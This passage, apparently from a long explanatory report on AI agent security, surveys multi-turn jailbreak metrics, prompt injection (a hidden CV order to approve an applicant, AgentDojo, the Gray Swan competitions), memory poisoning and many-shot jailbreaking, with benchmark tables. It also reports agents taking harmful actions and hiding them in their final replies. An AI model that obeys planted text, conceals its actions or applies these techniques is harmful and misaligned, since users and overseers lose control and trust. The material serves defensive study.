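| Agent B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both agents end with a failure rate of 50%. But agent A fails on two tasks at the first strategy, one more at the second and two more at the third, while agent B fails on none until the third. An adversary with time for only one strategy would succeed twice against A and never against B. The worst possible score with this budget is 3, for an agent that fails every task immediately.

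RMJD doesn't replace the final rate, because different histories can have the same sum. Shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 also add up to 1.0, although that agent ends with fewer failures than A. RMJD measures how many strategies an adversary has to try, not how many turns a conversation has to last, so an agent that gives way in the second turn of the first conversation gets the same RMJD as one that gives way in its tenth. RMJD ranked the five STING models in an order similar to that of their AgentHarm scores, with Qwen3-Next failing most readily and Claude Sonnet 4.5 least readily.

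### Language and reasoning effort

Talokar and colleagues used the same approach to compare languages. They looked at the chance that the next strategy works when all earlier ones have failed, which is one in eight for agent A at the second strategy. They estimated how this chance changed when the same task was in Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu or Telugu instead of English. Earlier studies had found chatbots easier to jailbreak in languages with less training data, but the agents showed no such pattern. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Each model did about equally well on harmless tasks in every language, so weaker skills in some languages don't seem to be hiding a pattern.

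EPFL's article adds that attacks could become dramatically more successful when attackers switched languages between stages. The closest figures in the paper count a task as a success if the adversary succeeded in any of the seven languages, which raises the rate for GPT-5.1 from 44% in English to 77%. The higher figure pools separate runs, so the adversary had up to 70 strategies instead of ten, and the rise may have little to do with language.

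More reasoning reduced harmful completion, but only up to a point. These are the AgentHarm scores for GPT-5.1 at three settings of reasoning effort:

| Language | None | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34.1 | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| Ukrainian | 37.1 | 32.0 | 35.0 |
| Telugu | 40.5 | 32.9 | 35.4 |

Medium effort was safer than high effort in all three languages, but only by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Each score has a margin of error of about five points, so this is weak evidence that too much reasoning does harm. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next scored 8 to 11 points lower than the version without reasoning. In English, though, the adversary completed its whole plan slightly more often against the reasoning version (87.5% versus 85.2%). The two measures can differ because a model may satisfy a request from its own knowledge without using the tools that AgentHarm checks for.

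### Simple defences

Talokar and colleagues tried three inexpensive defences on Qwen3-Next, with up to five strategies per prompt. The first was Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that examines each user message for signs of an attack. The second was OpenAI's moderation service, which they used to screen both the user's messages and the agent's replies. The third was a short system prompt that told the agent to refuse if the request or the conversation so far clearly revealed a harmful plan. The table shows how much each reduced the AgentHarm score relative to no defence:

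| Defence | Harmful tasks, English | Harmful tasks, average of seven languages | Harmless tasks, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 3.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Moderation service | 12.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Safety prompt | 38.9% | 37.3% | 5.7% |

The order fits the idea that a defence has to consider the whole conversation, since only the safety prompt directed attention to it. But the defences also differed in other ways. Prompt Guard, for example, looks for signs of jailbreaks and injected instructions, which a harmful request may lack if it looks ordinary.

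After a 38.9% cut, Qwen3-Next's English score is still about 41, higher than the 35.1 it got on single requests with no defence. The safety prompt had a similar effect on Gemini 3 Flash, cutting its English score by 41.1%, but it cut GPT-5.1's by only 13.8%. A stricter classifier would not necessarily be better. Llama Guard, another Meta filter, rejected 47.2% of the harmless prompts in a preliminary test, and Talokar and colleagues left it out of the main comparison.

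*TACT-Bench* (2026) tested two other defences, Tool-Guard and Policy-Guard, on six assistants that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Under attacks that adapted to the conversation, the average failure rate fell from about 39% to 31% with Tool-Guard and 30% with Policy-Guard. Tool-Guard improved every assistant's score for selective trustworthiness, a measure that accounts for lost capability. Policy-Guard slightly lowered that score for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

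## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and the adversary puts an instruction in something the agent reads during an ordinary task. The adversary doesn't have to talk to the agent or even have an account with the company that runs it.

### From planted text to action

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to score job applications, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in his CV that orders any AI system to approve him. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agent has to read the CV to score it, so the hidden sentence enters the context along with the system prompt and the recruiter's request. If the sentence resembles the instructions that the model learned to follow in training, the model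 may approve the applicant.

Labels around the CV would not be enough to stop the model from following instructions hidden in it. Inside a language model there is only ever the "next token", as David C puts it, so the labels are tokens too, and the model has to learn to heed them, as with the role labels in Codex.

The software that carries out the agent's tool calls has no record of which text led to them. If the agent is allowed to book interviews, the software will book one whether the recruiter or the CV prompted the call. In computer security, a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks is called a confused deputy. Developers can protect a conventional program by making it check who authorized each request. A language model can't do this reliably, because the recruiter's request and the CV shape its output together. David C therefore calls such models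 "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of hoping for a complete fix.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

Security professionals often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. If a poorly written website builds these commands by pasting in whatever visitors type into a form, a visitor can type SQL and make the database run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

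A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train the model to give some text priority, and they can mark untrusted text or screen for suspicious passages. David C objects that all these measures try to add a distinction to a technology that lacks it, so prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. OpenAI takes a similar view, writing that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

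This argument explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted instructions. It doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed, because a model may still learn to tell instructions from data most of the time.

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, when few language models had tools. That September, the software developer Simon Willison wrote about prompt injection attacks on GPT-3, and Riley Goodside showed that a user's input could make GPT-3 disregard its developer's directions. Researchers call this direct injection because the hostile text comes from the user. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) described indirect injection, in which the text comes from a third party. For agents, "prompt injection" now usually means the indirect kind.

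### Commands and false premises

The hidden sentence in the CV is a command. Planted text can also persuade the agent by giving it false facts, a false claim of authority or a plausible reason to do what the adversary wants.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has to take the amount and the payee from the file. If a swindler has changed the account number, the agent will send the money to the wrong person while doing exactly what the user asked, even though the file contains no instruction that the agent should have ignored.

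A rule against following outside instructions therefore covers only part of the problem. Reflection gives its agents such a rule. Tool output may supply values for the next step, such as a file path, but may not determine what that step is. An agent that followed this rule perfectly would ignore the command in the CV but still pay the swindler. To avoid that, it would have to check the account number against a source the swindler doesn't control.

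An injected request usually comes with false authority and plausible reasons that make it look like part of the job. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a shift toward this approach. Early attacks could be as simple as adding direct orders to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. As models became better at ignoring such orders, attackers borrowed from social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. Outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT in 2025, in which an email resembling routine office correspondence claimed that the assistant had authority to handle an employee's details. In testing with one particular user request, the attack worked 50% of the time.

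OpenAI argues that filters usually miss attacks of this kind, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie, so it caps refunds as well as training the worker to spot liars. OpenAI bases this account on its own experience and doesn't say what share of attacks rely on persuasion. It says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. *Understanding prompt injections*, an older explanation on its website, also classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering.

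The Google DeepMind paper *AI Agent Traps* uses a broader category. According to Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026), the paper defines a trap as adversarial content in a web page or other digital resource, designed to exploit a visiting agent. The technology news site The Decoder lists the paper's six categories by target: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory, its actions, the interplay of several agents, and the human who supervises it. A hidden order could be a trap for perception, while a page with slanted wording but no instructions could be a trap for reasoning. The researchers compare securing agents to teaching self-driving cars to reject tampered traffic signs. One of them says every category has a documented demonstration. Such demonstrations show that the traps are possible, but not how common or effective they are.

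### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the framework behind CAISI's tests, is the best-known test of prompt injection. Debenedetti and colleagues gave it four simulated environments with 74 tools between them, and paired every user task with every adversary's goal in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Adversary's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
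| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the planted text appears somewhere a third party could plausibly control, such as an incoming email. The agent has to work out for itself how to complete the user's task, which can take up to 18 tool calls. Code then checks the environment to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the adversary wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might also work on the judge.

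The first tests used models from 2024 and a single generic attack, a message telling the agent to do the adversary's task before the user's. The success rate depended heavily on the setting. With GPT-4o, the attack worked in 92% of the Slack cases, where the adversary controlled much of the text that the tools returned. It never worked for one travel goal that required two unrelated harmful actions, because the agent often completed only one of them. Attacks tended to succeed more often against more capable models, but these models may not have been more likely to accept the adversary's task, since weaker models often accepted it and then failed to carry it out.

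Leading models have since learned to resist this sort of attack. In November 2026, Reflection published results for 11 open-weight models on AgentDojo's tasks and on those of a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. It used AgentDojo's standard attack for both and gave the models no defensive instructions. The table shows the attack success rate for seven of them:

| Model | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn tasks |
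|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 38.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 45.4% |

Reflection ran the models in its own agent software, so these figures aren't comparable with published AgentDojo scores. Muse Glimmer matched Beam on one set of tasks but did far worse on the other, which shows that a score can depend on the tasks even when the attack stays the same. The attacks also disrupted legitimate work. Inkling 1T completed 83.5% of the AgentDojo tasks without an attack and 51.2% with one.

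### What a fixed attack leaves out

A model that resists one fixed message may still fail against an adversary who keeps trying. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is very easy to build a weak defence against any one attack, and they designed AgentDojo to let others add new attacks.

Reflection commissioned the security company Gray Swan to test Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios the attacker could find a working attack by trying repeatedly. The attacker had been trained against Claude models, so it may not have been well suited to Beam.

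Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had almost perfect scores in Reflection's test, but Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the three had remarkably low resistance to a capable automated attacker. All of the models they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

Adaptation may not explain the whole contrast, because the adversary's goals also differed. In AgentDojo the goals are explicitly malicious, so a model can pass by recognising a harmful action, even if it would follow a harmless planted instruction. Kurakin and colleagues instead used mostly harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request. This tests more directly whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source. It is also harsher, because it counts some failures that would do the user no direct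 harm.

### The 2025 competition

Public competitions can also find attacks that a fixed test would miss. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes an early one that Microsoft helped organise. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results of the largest reported in that period, which ran on Gray Swan's website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The competition's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 agents, each running a different model, break their rules in 44 simulated deployments. More than 60,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Every agent committed at least one violation of every kind tested.

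These totals mix prompt injection with attacks by the user in the chat. Success rates per session, which could include several attempts, separate the two:

| Violation | Hostile user | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | Not reported |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
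| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text was most effective at causing prohibited actions. But participants chose which type of attack to use and where, so the two columns don't cover the same people attempting the same things.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. An ordinary adversary would succeed less often, because these attacks had already worked on at least one model. But an adversary with access to someone else's attacks doesn't need to invent new ones.

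### The 2026 successor

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the later Gray Swan competition that CAISI helped analyse. The competition tested only planted text, and most scenarios added a requirement that the agent take the harmful action and also give the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. This matters because users tend to read the reply and skip the long record of tool calls. For example, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary.

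Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Agents that called tools through text were the easiest to attack (4.8%), followed by those that operated a screen (3.1%) and those that wrote code (2.5%).

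Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were within a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before they planted their text, and they knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates leave out harmful actions that the agent revealed to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The organisers also switched off reasoning in most of the models. When they replayed attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without, so the other models might have been somewhat less vulnerable with reasoning on.

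In the replays, attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models would therefore make strong models look safer than they are.

The competition's results give some support to OpenAI's view of injection as social engineering. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and two of the three most successful were familiar forms of social pressure. But each of these two succeeded only slightly more often than attempts overall (about 4% of the time, compared with 3.2%).

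### Size and capability

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found only a limited relation between a model's robustness and its size or capability. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on standard tests, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and barely helped o3-mini.

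In the 2026 competition, the correlation between the attack success rate and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was −0.31. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the result wasn't statistically significant. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so a strong relation is still possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than capability alone.

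### Later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the injection competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection. Kurakin and colleagues write that human attackers may be close to exhausting the attacks they can find in this format. When old attacks from the competition are replayed, they now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But Gray Swan shares attack data with the developers to help them improve their models, so some of the improvement may be specific to similar attacks.

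Organisers have responded by changing the format of their contests. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes another competition, held in March and April 2026, between 21 automated attackers and 20 automated defenders, all running on the small open model gpt-oss-20b. In a baseline test with that model on both sides, the attack success rate was above 70% in seven of 21 scenarios and below 20% in nine, including three with no successful attacks. When scenarios differ this much, the average success rate depends largely on which ones the organisers include.

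## Longer tasks: more turns, more untrusted text, lasting memory

Most tests of prompt injection use a short task and a single planted text. A working agent may read hundreds of emails or web pages for one job and keep notes for the next. That gives an adversary more chances to plant text, even if the model resists each attempt as well as it would in a short task.

### How exposure adds up

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of obeying each hostile item it reads, and the items are independent. By the same formula as for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one error after *K* items is 1 − 0.99^*K*, which is about 18% after 20 items and 63% after 100. The total risk rises even though the chance of error on each item stays the same.

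Most of what an agent reads is harmless, however. If one page in a thousand contained an attack, as in the earlier shopping example, an agent that opened 100 pages would go wrong about 0.1% of the time. The risk is much higher if the adversary knows where the agent will look and can fill that place with hostile text.

Real items are not independent, which can make the true figure lower or higher. Hostile items often resemble one another, so an agent that resists one copy of an attack will probably resist the next. If one agent never obeys a certain attack and another obeys it 2% of the time, their average is still 1%, but after 100 copies the average chance of at least one error is 43% instead of 63%, because the first agent never fails.

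The true figure is higher if each item makes the next more effective. An adversary who sees an attempt fail can try something else, and several passages that point the same way may sway an agent that would ignore any one of them. If the chance of an error started at 1% and rose by one percentage point with each item, the chance of at least one error in 20 items would be 90%, compared with 18% at a constant 1%.

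### Text that the agent rereads

The arithmetic also treats each item as a single chance to fail. But the agent rereads an instruction in the first tool result at every later step. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, looked at whether early text does more damage. They ran an undefended agent with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo and grouped the cases by the number of tool calls in the task and the round in which the planted text first appeared. The table shows the attack success rate:

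| Tool calls in the task | Text appears in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3% | 35.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 4 | 60.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 0.0% |

Wen and colleagues attribute the pattern to rereading, since early text has more chances to influence the agent. But the agent also has fewer steps left to act on text that appears late, which would produce a similar pattern. The rounds also involve different user tasks, and some of the groups may be small. For example, 2 successes in 13 cases would give the reported 15.4%, and 1 in 17 would give 5.9%.

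Keeping raw tool output out of the main agent's context cut the overall success rate from 30.7% to 2.2%. This doesn't isolate the effect of rereading, because it also prevents the main agent from reading the planted text the first time.

In a separate breakdown by task length, success peaked at two tool calls, fell, and rose again at four. But Wen and colleagues weighted these rates by how common each length was, so the peak may only reflect the many short tasks in AgentDojo.

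### AgentLAB

*AgentLAB*, which Jiang and colleagues released in February 2026, has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. Its attacks belong to five families:

- Intent hijacking: a user talks the agent into a harmful task over several messages.
- Tool chaining: a user splits a harmful task into tool calls that each look harmless.
- Objective drifting: planted text gradually changes the goal that the agent pursues, which can also drift without an adversary.
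- Task injection: several planted texts lead the agent to do a harmful task alongside the user's own.
- Memory poisoning: planted text leaves false entries in the agent's memory, which later make a harmful action seem acceptable.

Language models plan the attacks, write them and revise them in response to what the agent does. Depending on the family, they get between 5 and 20 turns. An attack counts as a success only if it fully achieves its goal. The table shows the success rates in per cent. For comparison, the last column gives the result of a single planted message, AgentDojo's standard attack:

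| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning | Task injection | Single message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 92.2 | 48.0 | 93.1 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 34.6 | 86.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 63.3 | 79.9 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 73.7 | 51.3 | 21.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 43.1 | 41.0 |
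| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 5.3 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model's resistance to one family of attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection but failed in 73.3% of the tool-chaining cases, where each request could pass for ordinary work. Gemini 3 Flash mostly kept to its objective but was the most vulnerable to memory poisoning. The paper's overall averages don't show these differences. Its 69.9% average for GPT-5.1 also seems to be a mistake, since the model's five results average 60.2%.

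The last two columns suggest that spreading an injection over several turns makes it more effective, at least against four of the six models. Length may not be the only reason. The single message is a fixed text that had been public since 2024, so developers could have trained their models to resist it. The longer attack used text written for each case and adjusted during the attack. A fairer comparison would give a single-message attacker the same freedom to adapt.

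Jiang and colleagues also varied the maximum number of turns for intent hijacking and task injection on GPT-4o and Qwen-3. Both attacks succeeded more often on both models as the limit rose. The success rate of task injection against GPT-4o rose from 0% with no attack turns to about 80% with five. Against Qwen-3, it had already levelled off at about 90% by the third turn, perhaps because only the hardest cases remained. Success rates also rose when the attacker could revise its text more often, but more gradually.

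### Single-attack defences over many turns

Jiang and colleagues then tested four defences designed for single attacks. Against a hostile user, they added a safety reminder to the system prompt or screened messages with Llama Guard. Against planted text, they repeated the user's request at every round or used a small classifier to look for instructions in tool results. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the six models:

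| Attack | No defence | Safety reminder | Llama Guard | Repeated request | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 56 | 24 | 53 | – | – |
| Tool chaining | 91 | 72 | 54 | – | – |
| Objective drifting | 56 | – | – | 33 | 15 |
| Task injection | 54 | – | – | 47 | 12 |
| Memory poisoning | 51 | – | – | 32 | 38 |

The reminder more than halved intent hijacking but did much less against tool chaining. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut hijacking from 27.2% to 6.9% and left tool chaining at 57.9%. Repeating the request didn't help Qwen-3 against task injection (93.1% without it, 95.1% with it).

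Jiang and colleagues conclude that such defences don't reliably protect agents over many turns. That is true of the defences as a group, but the classifier removed more than three quarters of the successful task injections. It was less useful against memory poisoning, possibly because a false statement about the user's habits doesn't look like an instruction. These rates don't measure how much legitimate text the classifier also blocked.

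The same research group later proposed a defence that follows the whole task. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that early warning signs of an attack get lost as the context grows. Their system keeps a separate running summary of anything relevant to security and checks each proposed action against it. It cut the success rate of one tool-chaining attack from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of legitimate tasks. Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning and goal drift from its scope.

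### Memory carries text into later sessions

An agent with lasting memory may save planted text and load it again weeks later, instead of losing it when the session ends. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak every invoice from then on.

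Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, compare this to stored cross-site scripting, a web attack in which someone puts malicious code in a site's saved data and the code runs when other people visit. In both cases, the harm can occur long after the attacker has left. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) note in *Bad Memory* that OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of software security risks, made memory poisoning a separate entry in its December 2025 list for agents.

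The attack succeeds only if the agent stores the text, a later session loads it, and the agent then acts on it. Xie and colleagues measured each step in 486 cases with five models, counting text stored in ordinary files and application data as well as in memory. On average, the agent stored the text in 77.4% of cases, a later session loaded 86.3% of what was stored, and the agent acted on 64.6% of what was loaded. The whole attack succeeded 41.9% of the time.

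Models can be weak at different steps. In the finance scenarios, GLM-5.1 stored the text 50.0% of the time but acted on 77.8% of what it later loaded. Llama 3.1-8B stored the text 89.2% of the time but acted on 23.3% of what it loaded. The adversary's aim mattered even more. Attacks meant to plant false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attacks meant to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for those that targeted its preferences.

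### Which false memories take effect

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested newer models with documents designed to make an assistant remember something false about its user. They examined the steps separately and placed the false memories in the store themselves for the later ones, because otherwise a model that rarely stored them would have left too few cases to study. The table covers memories meant to influence an agent's actions, with all figures in per cent:

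| Model | Stored | Retrieved for a related task | Acted on in a related task | Acted on in an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 | 6 |

The last two columns count only cases where the memory was already in the model's context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mostly at the first step. Once a false memory was in its context, the model usually acted on that memory in a related task. It was also less resistant to false preferences and beliefs, storing 64.2% of them.

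Unrelated tasks were much safer, partly because the memory system retrieved the false entry for them only 13% to 18% of the time. An adversary therefore has to guess what the user will do later, though that may be easy for routine tasks like sharing files.

The storage rates also depend on the strength of the attack and on the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false preferences and beliefs under the main attack but only 4.2% under a simpler one from earlier work. It also stored fewer false memories when it ran in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

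Gadgil and colleagues found storage much harder to achieve in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. These agents keep their standing notes in plain text files, which outside text rarely got them to overwrite. The researchers suggest that the agents treat these files as more privileged than other text. They tried such attacks only in a preliminary exploration, so a more determined attacker might do better.

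Hostile entries that were already in the files did affect the current session and later ones. An adversary doesn't always have to trick the agent into writing them, because developers often share these files in public repositories, and a user who copies one adopts every instruction in it.

### How long a planted memory lasts

Yang and colleagues followed a single hostile tool result through sequences of ordinary tasks, with no further action by the adversary. They compared five memory systems, mainly with GPT-5.6 Luna. These are the results, in per cent, when all the tasks in a sequence came from the same field, such as banking or travel:

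| Memory system | Hostile text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 38.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 24.7 |

All five systems used the same model, so the differences come from how they save and select text. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session and may drop the hostile part. Graphiti saves the text but returns short facts that can leave out the hostile part.

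Errors in the Letta results were far from independent of one another. If each later task had a separate 15.3% chance of going wrong, a sequence with only two later tasks would have had a 28% chance of at least one error, and the average sequence had more than seven later tasks. Yet only 16.7% of sequences had any errors, so the errors must have been concentrated in a few sequences, in which the agent repeatedly followed the planted text.

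Hostile text can also spread within the memory. An agent that acts on it may record what it did, which creates a new entry with the same content. In A-MEM, about 40% of the later tasks in which the agent retrieved the hostile text involved such copies, with or without the original. Deleting the original entry may therefore not remove the hostile text from memory.

An adversary can do more damage by tailoring the text to the memory system. Tailored text raised the share of later tasks affected from 15.3% to 46.3% in Letta and from 21.0% to 44.0% in A-MEM, but only from 7.8% to 9.3% in Graphiti.

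A long history can weaken the attack, because harmless memories compete with the hostile one. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations before introducing the tailored text, then ran tasks from several fields. With this history, every system retrieved the text less often, and Letta's agent never acted on it. Memora's agent acted on it in only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45.2% of the sequences included at least one such task.

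Time had a less consistent effect. In sequences of up to 60 tasks without the added history, the planted text's influence faded in four of the systems. In Letta, the text still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, probably because Letta keeps part of its memory permanently in the context.

### Protection and real attempts

Existing defences against prompt injection give incomplete protection against memory poisoning, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, telling the assistant not to form memories from outside content cut the storage of false preferences and beliefs from 88.6% to zero on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 99.8% to 94.6% on GPT-5.5. An automatically refined version of the instruction cut the rate on Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but it rose again to 64.6% after the attack was adapted.

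Companies have already tried to promote themselves by planting memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 ordinary businesses in fields including health and finance. Many hid a request to remember the company as a trusted source behind a button that offered an AI summary of a page. The count includes attempts whether or not they worked. Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

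## Learning bad behaviour from examples in a long prompt

Text in the context can influence a model by example, without giving it orders or false information. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with one more English word, the model usually translates that word too. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the prompt while its internal settings stay the same.

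Many-shot jailbreaking uses a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt to get around its safety training. The prompt contains a long series of made-up exchanges, or "shots", in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. When the model reaches the real request, it may continue the pattern. Such prompts became practical in 2023, when the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to millions.

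### Results on Claude 2.0 and its contemporaries

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the effect mainly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The table shows how often it gave a harmful answer, in per cent, for four kinds of request:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
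| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues summarise their results as showing no effect with 5 examples and a consistent effect with 256, but the number needed varied with the behaviour. Claude 2.0 insulted users in reply to harmless questions more than half the time after about 8 examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. The researchers saw no plateau even with the longest prompts in the table, which had nearly 70,000 tokens, although the rate of discriminatory answers rose by only three percentage points between the last two rows.

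Other models of the time behaved similarly. On yes-or-no questions designed to reveal psychopathic attitudes, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 all adopted the harmful answers after about 128 examples. Part of the team also repeated the main experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded in 31% of attempts against Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier method on that benchmark.

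The basic form of the attack requires access to a model's API, because chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert a false conversation history.

### The power law

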